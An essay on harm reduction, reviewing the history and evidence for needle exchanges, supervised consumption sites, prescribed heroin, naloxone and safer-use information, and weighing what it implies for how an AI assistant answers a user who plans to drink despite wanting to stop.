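# Harm reduction as a model for how AI assistants should help users with compulsive behavior

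## What harm reduction is, and the question it raises for AI assistants

Harm reduction refers to public-health policies and practices that lower the damage done by a risky behavior without requiring people to stop in order to get help. It developed in response to heroin injection, and its best-known form is the needle exchange, which gives sterile injecting equipment to people who inject drugs and takes back used equipment. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* (Hawk, Coulter and colleagues, 2017) lists alcohol, tobacco, sex work and eating disorders among the fields to which practitioners have since extended it. People also write to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shortly before doing something risky, and the companies that build these assistants have to decide what the reply should contain.

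Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to stop drinking. A few days later he returns to the conversation, says he is going to drink tonight, and asks how to do it with less risk.

The assistant could refuse to discuss tonight's drinking, remind him that he wanted to stop, and perhaps give him a helpline number. It could also comply as asked, ignoring his earlier message and treating him like anyone planning a night out. Or it could give risk-reducing help, which makes acting on a craving less dangerous without urging him to act on it or demanding that he give it up. For alcohol, this means advising him to eat beforehand, not to drive, not to combine alcohol with opioids or sleeping pills, and to have someone sober nearby. The assistant would also explain the signs of alcohol poisoning and when to call an ambulance. If he has been drinking heavily every day, it would warn him that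 stopping abruptly can be dangerous and calls for a doctor. The reply can mention that he had wanted to stop and offer to talk about that, but he does not have to accept the offer to get the safety advice.

Compliance and risk-reducing help overlap a good deal on his literal question, since he asked about risk. They differ on follow-up questions. For example, if he then asks which drink will get him drunk fastest, an assistant that simply complies will tell him.

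### The contrast with abstinence

An abstinence-based approach aims to get people to stop an activity, or makes stopping a condition of help. Harm reduction accepts that many people will not stop, at least for now, and works on the consequences. King (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, reports that nearly everyone who defines harm reduction does so through this contrast. *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions*, a review of services for homeless adults, explains that clients must abstain to stay in an abstinence-based program, while harm reduction programs let clients choose whether to abstain.

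The term "harm reduction" is too broad to identify the practice by itself. *Defining harm reduction* (1995) acknowledges that almost any drug policy tries to reduce harm, including abstinence programs, and King adds that, taken literally, the term would also cover speed limits and seat belts. In *The definition of harm reduction*, Lenton and Single (1998) proposed a stricter test, under which a program counts if its primary goal is to reduce harm rather than use, it does something for people who continue to use drugs, and it tries to show that it will probably reduce harm. King observes that, in practice, people apply the label to programs for behavior that is illegal or stigmatized, or for people who are themselves stigmatized or badly off.

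The field has never agreed on whether abstinence can be one of harm reduction's goals. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2021) ranks keeping people alive as the most urgent aim and calls abstinence "difficult to achieve but desirable." The National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Principles of Harm Reduction* puts abstinence on a spectrum with safer use and managed use, and measures success by quality of life. A Dutch paper, *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, calls stopping the ultimate goal, while *Defining harm reduction* treats the practice as neutral about long-term goals. Hawk and colleagues, who interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff at an American HIV clinic, concluded that providers should neither prioritize abstinence nor assume that the patient wants it. But in *A qualitative exploration of health care workers’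 approaches to relational harm reduction*, seven of the health workers (30%) described harm reduction as a kind of stepping-stone to abstinence.

This disagreement changes little at a needle exchange, where a worker who hopes every client will quit hands out the same needles as one who doesn't. But it does change what counts as success. Psychiatric News' *`Harm Reduction' Controversial in Alcohol Treatment* describes trials that commonly sorted patients by whether they drank at all. Few abstained completely, so the medications looked ineffective. The disagreement also matters for the man who plans to drink tonight. Abstinence is his own stated aim, so an assistant can mention it without assuming a goal for him.

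Hawk and colleagues describe a case that illustrates this attitude. A patient at the clinic injected drugs every day, and her provider did not expect to talk her out of it. He asked only that she take her HIV medication before she injected. She did, and a colleague reported that the virus in her blood had stayed undetectable.

### Amsterdam, Liverpool and the HIV epidemic

Harm reduction began partly as help that people who used drugs gave each other. *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice* describes how drug users informally distributed sterile syringes, a practice that later became part of public health policy.

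The first official needle exchange program started in Amsterdam in 1984, after a local supply problem. Heroin had reached the city in 1972, and from 1979 a mobile clinic distributed methadone, a longer-acting opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin. People could get it even if they were still using other drugs. *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* (van Santen, Coutinho and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in 1983 the main pharmacy in the city center stopped selling cheap injecting equipment because customers complained. The worry at the time was hepatitis B. A drug users' union proposed free needles, but the health service feared that used ones would end up in the street, so they agreed to exchange new needles for used ones.

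This small service grew into a large one because of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The union had opposed a study of HIV among drug users, partly because it believed the exchanges already made an epidemic unlikely. The first results, from 308 drug users in 1986, showed HIV antibodies in 28% of those without symptoms. Nearly all the infected people had injected drugs. Amsterdam exchanged 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 and 720,000 in 1988.

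In Edinburgh, by contrast, the main supplier of injecting equipment had closed, and pharmacists had stopped selling syringes at the request of the police. When researchers tested stored blood from 164 people who injected drugs, 51% of the samples were positive for HIV, according to Exchange Supplies' *The history of needle sharing*. Users described gatherings where ten to twenty people shared one syringe.

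Health workers in Liverpool wanted to get ahead of the virus. The region already had a drop-in center, opened in 1985, whose job was to give clear information about drugs to anyone who asked, as O’Hare recalls in *From local to global*; he became its director in the mid-1980s. In October 1986 the center began exchanging needles out of a converted toilet. On paper this was illegal. Shapiro, in *Guerrilla public health*, tells how the head of the local drugs squad promised not to arrest people for carrying needles and how the city's newspaper agreed to hold the story for six weeks; about 300 people who had never been near a drug service turned up in the first few. The wider Mersey program, as eCampusOntario's *Emergence of Harm Reduction* describes it, combined the exchange with methadone prescribing and with outreach workers who looked for people the services had missed. (Liverpool was not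 quite the first in Britain: Exchange Supplies gives that place to Peterborough, also in 1986.)

The British government announced its own pilot scheme that December. In 1988 its drug advisers said that stopping the virus mattered more than getting people off drugs. They set out a series of goals that began with less sharing of equipment and ended with abstinence.

The United States was slower, although HIV prevalence among people who injected drugs in New York City had reached 50% by the mid-1980s. Des Jarlais (2017), in *Harm reduction in the USA*, describes how opponents in 1988 barred federal money for exchanges until the health secretary found them "safe and effective," while the government refused to fund the research that could have shown it. The secretary made the finding in 1998, but the ban stayed. Congress effectively lifted it only after an HIV outbreak in a rural Indiana county,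 with 181 new infections in 2015.

### How the practices work

At a needle exchange, people trade used needles and syringes for sterile ones. Many programs also offer condoms, tests for HIV and hepatitis, referral to treatment, and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The exchange itself addresses a narrow, physical harm. Blood left in a syringe can carry HIV to the next person who uses it, and having their own syringe protects that person from this route of infection. They still use the same heroin without knowing its strength, can still overdose, and are still dependent. HIV can also still spread through sex, where the first British evaluation found a marked lack of impact.

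A supervised consumption site is a place where people use drugs they bring with them while trained staff stand by to treat an overdose. Amsterdam had unofficial "heroin cafés" in the 1970s. The first official Dutch site opened in Maastricht in 1996, and van Santen and colleagues count 24 in the country by 2018. The sites provide sterile equipment and, most importantly, company, so that someone who stops breathing is not left alone. But they protect people only while they are inside, and King points out that they don't address many other harms of illicit drug use, including the negative aspects of addiction itself.

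Safer-use information covers interactions, warning signs and emergency responses, and is given to people who may use a drug anyway. It has been controversial. In the early 1980s, after several young people had suffocated while sniffing glue, a British institute published a leaflet on the practice for teachers and health workers. It included advice on avoiding suffocation for those who were going to sniff glue regardless. The press called it a glue sniffers' charter, and for a while the institute risked losing its government funding. In 1987 the Liverpool researcher Russell Newcombe argued that people who had already chosen to use drugs, whatever the drug, should have information to lower the risks.

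The best-documented early example is "Chill Out," a leaflet about ecstasy that the Mersey unit published in 1992. After a teenager collapsed at a Manchester club in 1989 and died, Alan Matthews, a drugs worker, looked into such cases. He came to suspect the combination of a stimulant and heat, which had killed a racing cyclist in 1967. The leaflet told dancers to keep cool and hydrated. The Daily Star urged parents to throw the unit's director into the River Mersey, but similar advice soon appeared in government campaigns.

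Information can prevent a harm only where ignorance helps cause it, and only if the reader remembers the information and acts on it, possibly while drunk. It doesn't change the drug, the dependence, or the fact that the person is alone. But it is the only one of these practices that an AI assistant can provide. An assistant cannot hand out syringes, and when a user stops typing, it cannot tell whether they have gone to bed or lost consciousness. The measured effects of needle exchanges and supervised consumption rooms, however good, therefore apply only indirectly to AI assistants.

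### Cravings that people wish they did not have

A craving is a strong urge to take a drug or do something else, and it can arise uninvited. Compulsive behavior is behavior that a person keeps repeating despite harm and finds unusually hard, though not necessarily impossible, to control. Philosophy Now's *Can Addicts Help It* describes the alcoholic's desire for drink as largely insatiable and catastrophically central to his life, but says he may still be able to control his drinking if he endures intense frustration.

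People also have opinions about their own cravings. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on this in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), and course notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. A second-order volition is narrower, and means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no such volition is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want it to make him take the drug.

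Frankfurt describes three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to act on the craving. He takes the drug anyway, and he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own." The willing addict has an equally strong craving and is delighted with it. The "wanton" addict has never considered the matter and does not care which of his desires prevails. In Frankfurt's view, neither the willing nor the unwilling addict has free will, since each would take the drug whatever he thought about it. But the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for what he does, even though, as the philosopher Scanlon explains, it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada, 2017) defends this view on the grounds that both men lack control but only the willing addict's act expresses who he is.

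The unwilling addict disowns his craving, meaning he wishes he didn't have it or didn't act on it. Harm Reduction International's phrase "unable or unwilling to stop" covers both Frankfurt's willing addict and his unwilling one, and a needle exchange does not need to tell them apart. The Liverpool workers recorded a postcode, accepted false names, and did not require anyone to say whether he approved of his own wish to inject. The man who is going to drink tonight, however, has already told the assistant how he feels about his wish to drink. His first message expressed a wish about his desires, his second expressed the desire itself, and the assistant has both when it answers. Whether safer-use help respects him depends on how much weight the assistant should still give the first message after he has sent the second.

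Real drinkers are often less settled about what they want than Frankfurt's characters. Philosophy Now's *Addicts Mythmakers and Philosophers* describes Thad, who learned that his ability to endure suffering could not guarantee his abstinence, because he might temporarily come to think that drinking was okay. The man in the example may be similar, wanting to be rid of the craving at breakfast, thinking at six that one evening cannot matter, and feeling ashamed by midnight. Frankfurt allowed that second-order desires can conflict, and thought that a person who cannot resolve the conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition.

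Refusing this man's request at six follows what he wanted at breakfast, while complying as asked follows what he wants at six. Risk-reducing help accepts his plan for the evening as given and tries to keep him safe until the next morning. His preference at breakfast is also not obviously his true one just because it is more respectable. The Pomona notes ask students to think of someone who wishes they didn't have a desire but would be freer if they acted on it.

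## What the evidence shows about harm reduction

Whether safety advice would help the man who plans to drink tonight depends first on how likely he is to drink and how much harm results if he does. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. The figures in this table are invented.

| The assistant's reply | Chance that he drinks | Harm if he drinks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |
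| Advice that makes drinking much safer | 0.90 | 60 | 54 |
| Advice that makes drinking certain and only a little safer | 1.00 | 85 | 85 |

The advice in the second row makes him more likely to drink, but he is still better off than after a refusal. The advice in the third row leaves him worse off. Advice is better than refusal unless it raises the chance of drinking by a larger factor than it lowers the harm. The harm figure of 60 has to include the effect of any extra drinking if he feels protected and drinks more than he had planned.

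If someone is already 80% likely to drink, safety advice can raise that chance by at most a quarter, to 100%. Even then, the advice would lead to less expected harm than a refusal if it made the drinking more than a fifth less harmful. If someone is only 10% likely to drink, the chance could in principle rise tenfold, and the same advice could do more harm than it prevents. This favors giving safety advice to people who have announced a plan, and being somewhat cautious about pressing it on people who haven't.

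The psychologist Robert MacCoun brought this reasoning into the debate about drugs in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). He separated discouraging a behavior from getting people to do it less and from making it less harmful when they do it. He also distinguished harm per use from total harm, since a policy can make each use less harmful and still raise total harm if use grows enough. A public health working group, which Marlatt quotes in *Harm Reduction: Come As You Are*, expressed total harm as total use times the average harm per unit of use. The group thought governments had concentrated on the amount of use and neglected the harm per unit.

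The table leaves out his chance of quitting. Suppose that another year of drinking would do him 500 units of harm, and that after a refusal he has a 20% chance of stopping before that year begins. The expected harm of refusing is then 80 + 0.80 × 500 = 480. If the advice in the second row doesn't change his chance of quitting, its total is 54 + 400 = 454. If it lowers that chance to 14%, its total is 54 + 430 = 484, and refusing is better. A drop of about five percentage points cancels the benefit of a safer night. If the advice instead keeps him talking about his drinking and he becomes more likely to quit, its advantage grows.

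A critic of harm reduction can accept that clean needles prevent infections and still oppose needle exchanges. The critic might argue that the exchanges delay recovery or cause risk compensation, in which people engage in a risky behavior more because it has become safer.

### Needles and infections

Few researchers would deny sterile needles to a control group, so most studies compare people who use needle exchanges with people who don't. Des Jarlais recounts two early American results, neither of which is a count of new HIV infections. In Tacoma, people who used the exchange took fewer risks when injecting and caught hepatitis B less often than people who didn't. In New Haven, researchers tested returned syringes and found HIV antibodies in fewer and fewer of them. Using a mathematical model, they inferred that people were sharing less and probably infecting each other less.

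Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled studies that counted new HIV infections, in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission among people who inject drugs*. The rate of new infections was about a third lower among people exposed to the programs, although the margin of error just included no effect. In the six studies that the reviewers rated highest, the rate was 58% lower, and the margin of error excluded no effect.

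One well-known study found the opposite. Bruneau and colleagues (1997) followed people who injected drugs in Montreal and estimated that 33% of those who used the needle exchange would become infected with HIV, against 13% of those who did not. Adjusting for the differences they had measured did not remove the gap. The most likely explanation is that the exchange attracted the people at greatest risk, as its staff would have wanted. All the research on exchanges has this problem, because clients may be more careful or more desperate than other people who inject drugs, and researchers can adjust only for what their questionnaires cover.

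The results for hepatitis C are weaker. Platt and colleagues (2017) reviewed them for Cochrane, a medical evidence network, in *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission*. Across all regions, good access to sterile needles alone had no clear effect, though in the European studies it was associated with a 76% lower risk. Combining needles with methadone or similar treatment was associated with a 74% lower risk. Hepatitis C spreads more easily than HIV, including through shared spoons and filters, so a needle service has to cover more of people's injecting practices to have the same effect.

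Des Jarlais concludes that thirty years of American research has "unequivocally demonstrated" that harm reduction programs can minimize HIV transmission. That seems a little strong for a set of observational studies that includes the Montreal study. But their results are mostly consistent, and the mechanism is very simple by public health standards.

### Supervised consumption and deaths

Between 2017 and 2024, staff at Canada's federally authorized supervised consumption sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses, and no one is reported to have died on the premises. Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, cite this figure before turning to a harder question, which is whether fewer people die in the surrounding area. (Many of the 60,000 would have survived anyway, so it is not a count of lives saved.)

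The best-known evidence that supervised injection sites reduce overdose deaths comes from Insite, which opened in Vancouver in September 2003 as North America's first legal site. In *Reduction in overdose mortality*, Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011) used coroners' files to map every accidental overdose death from illicit drugs in the city from 2001 through 2005. They had decided beforehand to look within 500 meters of Insite, because more than 70% of its daily users lived that close. The death rate in that area fell by 35% after the site opened, from 253.8 to 165.1 per 100,000 person-years, compared with a 9% fall in the rest of the city. The team also checked whether methadone treatment had expanded faster near the site, and found nearly identical enrollment among clients who lived nearby and those who lived farther away.

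The numbers are small, with 56 deaths near the site before it opened and 33 after. The margin of error for the 35% reduction runs from no reduction to 58%. Gary Christian of Drug Free Australia, a group that opposes such sites, argued in a letter to the journal that a police crackdown in 2003 had driven drug users out of the neighborhood. The researchers replied that the crackdown had ended within weeks of the opening.

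The 35% fall in overdose deaths is also far more than supervision alone should produce, since Insite supervised about 5% of the injections in its neighborhood in those years. *Mitigating the heroin crisis in Baltimore*, a study of a proposed American site, describes an earlier estimate that assumed Insite prevents 5% of the neighborhood's overdose deaths, or about one a year. Either clients gained something from the site that protected them when they injected elsewhere, or part of the fall had another cause.

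Later studies cover more sites and, on the whole, find less benefit. Gariépy and colleagues found six from the years of the fentanyl crisis, all Canadian. The two that they rated at low risk of bias compared areas that opened sites with similar areas that did not. *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites* (Panagiotoglou, 2022) covers 25 sites that opened in 14 of British Columbia's 89 health areas. Reported overdoses, ambulance attendances and emergency visits declined, but deaths did not clearly change. The study excluded the Downtown Eastside, where Insite is and where overdose deaths were highest, because no other area resembled it. The Ontario study also detected no effect across the province, though deaths fell in two of its health districts, London and Thunder Bay.

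Studies without a comparison group gave more varied results. Edmonton had about six fewer opioid deaths a month after sites opened, while the number did not change in Lethbridge or Red Deer. In Toronto, deaths fell by 67% within 500 meters of a site and by 24% farther away, though the 24% drop was statistically unclear. Gariépy and colleagues rated the Toronto study at high risk of bias. In a 2026 correction to their review, they added that the Toronto researchers had also run an analysis adjusted for neighborhood differences, which also linked closeness to a site with fewer deaths.

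Even the older evidence is less settled than advocates suggest. Gariépy and colleagues report no change in local deaths for Sydney's supervised injecting site, while *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that nearby deaths fell from four a month to one. The same review rates the evidence on such sites as low or very low certainty.

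A supervised site can be very good at protecting the people inside it and still make little difference to a province, so the disappointing provincial results do not show that supervision fails. Most people who die of an overdose die at home, alone, and Ontario's sites cover less than 1% of the occasions on which someone in the province could overdose. Preventing every death on those occasions would lower the provincial total by around 1%, a change none of these studies could have detected.

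### Heroin from a clinic

Supervised heroin treatment has the most rigorous evidence of the practices here because researchers could randomly assign patients to it. Doctors prescribe pharmaceutical heroin to people whom other treatments have failed, and the patients inject it under observation at a clinic. Krieger (2026), a philosopher who argues that the practice is ethical, summarizes reviews of the trials in *An ethical defense of safer supply*. Heroin was better than methadone at keeping patients in treatment and reducing their use of street drugs, and it did well on health and crime.

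Prescribed heroin can have much better results than methadone. In a Canadian trial (Oviedo-Joekes et al., 2009, *Diacetylmorphine versus Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Addiction*), 88% of the heroin group stayed in treatment for a year or moved on to another treatment or abstinence, compared with 54% of the methadone group. In an English trial (Strang et al., 2010), two thirds of patients on injected heroin largely gave up street heroin, compared with about a fifth of those on oral methadone.

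These trials have weaknesses too. Patients knew which drug they were getting, and most had already done badly on methadone, so the control group received more of a treatment that had not worked for most of them. The heroin was still dangerous. Ten patients in the Canadian trial overdosed and six had seizures after injections, and they survived because staff were there to treat them. The trials show that using a known drug under a nurse's supervision is safer than using an unknown drug unsupervised. They give no reason to think that someone alone at home would get the same benefit from knowing more about heroin.

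### Naloxone and the economists' objection

Giving naloxone to drug users and their friends can reduce deaths only if it reaches enough overdoses in time. Walley and colleagues (2013) studied 19 Massachusetts communities as programs there trained people and handed out naloxone kits. Overdose death rates were 27% lower where some residents had enrolled, and 46% lower where more had, than where none had. The communities were not randomly assigned, so those that set up programs early may have differed in other ways.

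*Overdose rescues by trained and untrained participants and change in opioid use* covers 4,926 participants in the Massachusetts program who used drugs. Of these, 373 reported a total of 599 rescues, and 78 of the rescuers had never been trained. Trained and untrained rescuers did not differ significantly in whether they sought help, gave rescue breathing, stayed with the victim or succeeded with the naloxone. Some of the untrained people had presumably learned from friends. Still, it looks as if having the kit mattered more than taking the course.

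The most serious challenge to naloxone programs came from the economists Doleac and Mukherjee, who circulated a paper in 2018 and published a later version in 2022. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* compared American states that had widened access to naloxone at different times. After a state did so, opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose, and deaths did not fall on average. In the Midwest, deaths rose by about 14%. Doleac and Mukherjee attributed these results to risk compensation, meaning that some people used more, or used stronger drugs, because an overdose had become easier to survive. In terms of the formula, this would mean that naloxone lowered the harm of each use but extra use cancelled the gain.

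In *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction*, Packham (2022) compared American counties before and after they opened exchanges. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18%, which supports the older studies, but opioid deaths and hospital admissions rose.

Frank, Humphreys and Pollack (2018) objected to using state laws to study the effects of naloxone, because a law is a poor measure of how much naloxone people actually have. Rees and colleagues (2019) compared states and found that naloxone access laws were associated with roughly 10% fewer opioid deaths. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) found fewer deaths where the law let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, and no clear benefit from weaker laws. Emergency visits are also a poor measure of harm, because they may rise when naloxone saves people who would otherwise have died at home.

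Fentanyl also complicates both economists' papers. It reached different parts of the United States at different times in the same years, and officials tend to open an exchange or pass a naloxone law when they see more people dying. Statistical controls can remove some of the resulting bias, but probably not all.

Better Care Playbook (2025) describes a randomized study in which seven Colorado pharmacies either gave out naloxone with opioid prescriptions for ten months or carried on as usual. Patients at the naloxone pharmacies were three times as likely to receive it, and neither group took more risks. But these patients were filling prescriptions and had less reason than someone buying fentanyl on the street to take bigger risks because they had an antidote.

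Nobody has ruled out risk compensation. But the evidence that it is large enough to cancel naloxone's benefits depends on how the researcher handles a few state laws, and other competent researchers find an effect in the opposite direction. Packham's result is harder to dismiss because it has had less scrutiny, though it has the same timing problem.

### Whether safer use delays quitting

People who run harm reduction services often say that these services lead clients toward treatment, and some evidence supports this. Des Jarlais reports that New York City's small pilot exchange, which ran from 1988 to 1989, got participants into long-term treatment. Marshall and colleagues cite earlier work in which Insite's clients took up more addiction services. In *The impact of harm reduction on HIV and illicit drug use*, Ti and Kerr (2014) conclude from Vancouver's experience that harm reduction neither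 worsens drug use nor undermines treatment. Kerr also co-wrote the Insite study, and critics have complained that a small group of supporters produced much of the research on the site.

In March 2025, Alberta closed Red Deer's overdose prevention site, where people could use drugs under supervision. Day, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), with provincial funding, followed 381 of its clients and compared them with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that was still open. The share of the Red Deer group receiving methadone or a similar medication in a given week rose from 9.9% before the province announced the closure to 16.1% afterward. In Lethbridge, it rose less, from 12.0% to 14.4%. The study detected no change in ambulance calls for overdoses or in deaths. These results roughly fit the view that safer use keeps people from seeking treatment.

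The Canadian health information service CATIE gives several reasons for caution. Around the time of the closure, a mobile addiction clinic began operating near the old site in Red Deer, which could by itself explain the extra prescriptions. Hospital admissions rose among the former clients. The study was also so small that it could reliably detect only a change of about 96% or more in ambulance calls for overdoses. A formal critique by the Ontario Drug Policy Research Network (ODPRN, 2026) also cites errors in the statistical models and the researchers' undisclosed conflicts of interest.

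Opponents of the closure can point to a rise in emergency calls. Ambulance crews in Red Deer responded to 263 opioid emergencies in the nine months after the site closed, up from 124 in the same months of 2024, according to Red Deer Advocate's *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (2026). But carfentanil, which is far stronger than fentanyl, rose from 4% of the city's drug deaths in 2024 to 36% in 2025, and this could have increased emergencies even if the site had stayed open. Red Deer therefore provides little evidence for either side.

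Alberta closed the supervised consumption sites in Calgary and Lethbridge on June 30, 2026, without waiting for better evidence. The closures left three sites in the province, which moved the money to treatment centers, as Patterson (2026) reports in *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*.

### Information by itself

The studies that matter most for an assistant are those in which people received only information. Few such studies exist, and they rarely measure whether anyone was hurt.

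Studies show that people can learn safety information from a screen. Huhn, Garcia-Romeu and Dunn (2018), in *Opioid Overdose Education for Individuals Prescribed Opioids for Pain Management*, note that web-based courses had already improved what patients with opioid addiction knew about responding to an overdose. Their trial tested two versions of such a course on 197 people who took opioids for pain. Knowing the signs of an overdose is useful, but it doesn't ensure that people survive one.

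Drug checking, in which a service tests a sample of someone's drugs and reports what is in it, comes closer to behavior. *Music festival attendees' illicit drug use, knowledge and practices* cites an Austrian program in which two thirds of people said they would not take a drug found to contain something unexpected, and an Australian study in which three quarters of regular ecstasy users said they would not take a pill with unknown contents. These are stated intentions, and in the festival survey itself, between 13% and 39% of people, depending on the substance, did not know what they would do. In July 2026, *Discordant Drug Checking Results and Risk Reduction Behaviours*, by Tobias, Del Amo and colleagues, still described the effect of drug checking on behavior as little studied.

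Fentanyl test strips let people do a simple check of their drugs at home. Vickers-Smith, Gelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Fentanyl test strip use and overdose risk reduction behaviors*, followed 732 people who used drugs. Those who used strips scored higher on a scale of daily precautions than those who didn't (7.37 against 6.51), but reported just as many nonfatal overdoses. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for either a moderate benefit or a doubling of risk, and cautious people may be more likely to use strips. Still, the result is a reason to question the assumption that better-informed people are safer.

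Some trials tested more than information, but their results were also discouraging. *The Emergency Department as an Opportunity for Naloxone Distribution* describes a trial by Banta-Green and colleagues of 241 adults at risk of overdose in two American hospitals. One group received half an hour of education and counseling, along with naloxone to take home. Their records later showed as many opioid-related events as the records of the group that received ordinary care. The researchers suspected that 30 minutes could not do much for a group that was mostly homeless. In *Peer navigator intervention and opioid-related adverse events for emergency department patients*, Doran, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested a program that gave emergency patients support from a peer. Patients liked it, but it made no significant difference to later opioid-related harm.

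Coffin, Santos and colleagues (2017) reported a more encouraging result from San Francisco in *Behavioral intervention to reduce opioid overdose among high-risk persons*. They offered people who had survived an overdose four counseling sessions over a year. A counselor reviewed the overdoses they had had or seen and helped them plan how to avoid another. The counseled group had fewer overdoses than the comparison group, which received information and referrals, so the pilot suggests that a conversation about someone's own history works better than information. However, the pilot was small and took place before fentanyl dominated the city's drug supply. It is best read alongside the larger trial that followed, *Repeated-dose behavioral intervention to reduce opioid overdose among overdose survivors* (2025), which enrolled 268 people in San Francisco and Boston, nearly all of whom had used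 fentanyl.

Education might also explain why Insite seemed to prevent more deaths than its share of injections would suggest. *Mitigating the heroin crisis in Baltimore, MD, USA* cites researchers who thought that clients learned safer habits at the site and kept to them elsewhere. About a third of Insite's clients said they had received such education, and at the Sydney site 80% said it had changed how they injected. If the researchers are right, information saved lives, but it came from a nurse whom the clients saw regularly. The evidence is also limited to clients' own reports and the unexplained difference, in other researchers' figures, between the deaths prevented and the number expected.

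The clearest evidence for plain warnings may come from a natural experiment. In December 2014, a Dutch drug checking service found that pink ecstasy tablets stamped with the Superman logo contained PMMA, a much more toxic drug. Dutch authorities issued a national alert, and there were no known deaths from the tablets in the Netherlands. In Britain, which had no such service, four people died after taking them. One comparison of two countries proves little, but a warning could plausibly have made the difference, because users didn't know the tablets could kill them and only had to give up one pill to avoid the danger.

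There are proper trials of computer-delivered advice about alcohol, though they mostly test whether people drink less. *Personalised digital interventions for reducing hazardous and harmful alcohol consumption in community-dwelling populations* (Kaner et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of these trials, found that people who got digital advice drank about 23 grams of alcohol a week less than people who got little or none. That is somewhat under two standard American drinks. The effect is small, but it suggests that personalised digital advice does not, on average, make people drink more. Most of these programs encouraged people to cut down, which advice on how to get through a single night may not do.

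Researchers are only now setting up a direct comparison of providing information and providing equipment. A registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025) describes a study by Emma Kay with four groups: one gets fentanyl test strips by mail, one gets education about them, one gets both, and one gets only a list of places to find them. The study will not assign people to these groups at random. It was planned to begin in September 2026 and finish collecting the main data a year later.

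The evidence for safer-use information is thus much weaker than the evidence for sterile needles or supervised heroin treatment. No one has shown that a written reply can reduce harm from 100 to 60. If the advice about food, driving and sleeping pills reduced the harm of the man's drinking that evening from 100 to 95, a rise in his chance of drinking from 80% to 85% would be enough to cancel the benefit. No one has measured either effect for someone in his position. In the advice's favor, he had already decided to drink when he asked for it, so it is less likely to change his mind, and a few of the facts, such as the danger of combining alcohol with opioids, could matter a great deal if he did not know them.

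## The moral case for harm reduction and the charge of complicity

Krieger notes that defenders of harm reduction usually justify it by its results. If that is the only justification, the case for giving a drinker safety advice is as uncertain as the evidence that such advice works. But some defenders appeal to the dignity of the people harm reduction serves, and others to the special claims of people who are badly off. Neither argument fails if a trial finds no benefit. All three justifications face the objection that helping someone do a harmful thing more safely is still helping them do it.

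### Results, dignity and the worst off

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up the benefits and harms to everyone affected and favor whatever has the best total. On this view, handing out sterile needles is right because fewer people catch HIV. This argument depends on the figures being accurate. King asks what would follow if free naloxone turned out to increase drug use. If the harms outweighed the benefits, a utilitarian would have to stop giving it out.

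Arguing from results alone can also distort a service. In *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, Kleinig (2008) discusses a 2002 report for the Australian health department, which found that needle programs cost much less than treating the HIV and hepatitis C they prevent. Kleinig, a philosopher, supports the programs but was disturbed that the report was about saving taxpayers money and had little to do with the people injecting. He thought this made the government willing to pay to prevent expensive infections but much less interested in helping people with the dependence itself.

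In *Disgust or Dignity?* (2020), the philosopher Natalie Stoljar instead argues from doctors' existing duty to respect their patients' autonomy and dignity. She argues that this duty supports supervised consumption sites, as well as housing for homeless people who still drink or use drugs. Hathaway similarly wants advocates to base their case openly on human rights. What that commits them to depends on which rights they mean. *Public Health or Human Rights?* (Hunt, 2005) distinguishes a weak version of the human rights case, in which people who use drugs have a right to the same good treatment as other patients, from a strong version that adds a right to use drugs.

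An assistant would tell someone with a bad back not to combine his painkillers with alcohol, and the drinker has the same claim to that warning, whether or not anyone has a right to get drunk. This gives the assistant a reason to answer him even though nobody has measured the benefit of doing so. But evidence still matters, because if safety advice turned out to make drinkers clearly worse off, it would be hard to defend giving it out of respect for them.

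King, a bioethicist, thinks concern for the worst off is the real motive for harm reduction. This reflects prioritarianism, the principle that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He notes that many of the movement's most passionate supporters were activists fighting the oppression of people who inject drugs, and that nobody chose needle exchanges by comparing them with everything else a health budget could buy. He suspects the programs would rank badly in such a comparison. The Australian report suggests otherwise, at least for needles, but his main point doesn't depend on the ranking. Nobody demands proof of efficiency before treating a child with leukemia or rescuing a teenage soccer team from a cave, so demanding it only for patients who inject heroin implies that they deserve help less.

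King also argues that harm reduction programs count only some harms. Supporters of a supervised site count overdoses and discarded needles, but not a fall in nearby property values, the income of dealers whose customers stay alive, or the discomfort of a parent who has to explain why the state bans a drug and also provides a room to take it in. He compares the site to a special emergency team for drunk drivers who crash, which most people would think sends a harmful mixed message. Some of these harms are hard to measure, but King thinks advocates leave them out mainly because they reject the moral view behind them. If using drugs isn't wrong, tolerating it sends no harmful message. King agrees with them about this but objects that they present a moral judgment as a calculation.

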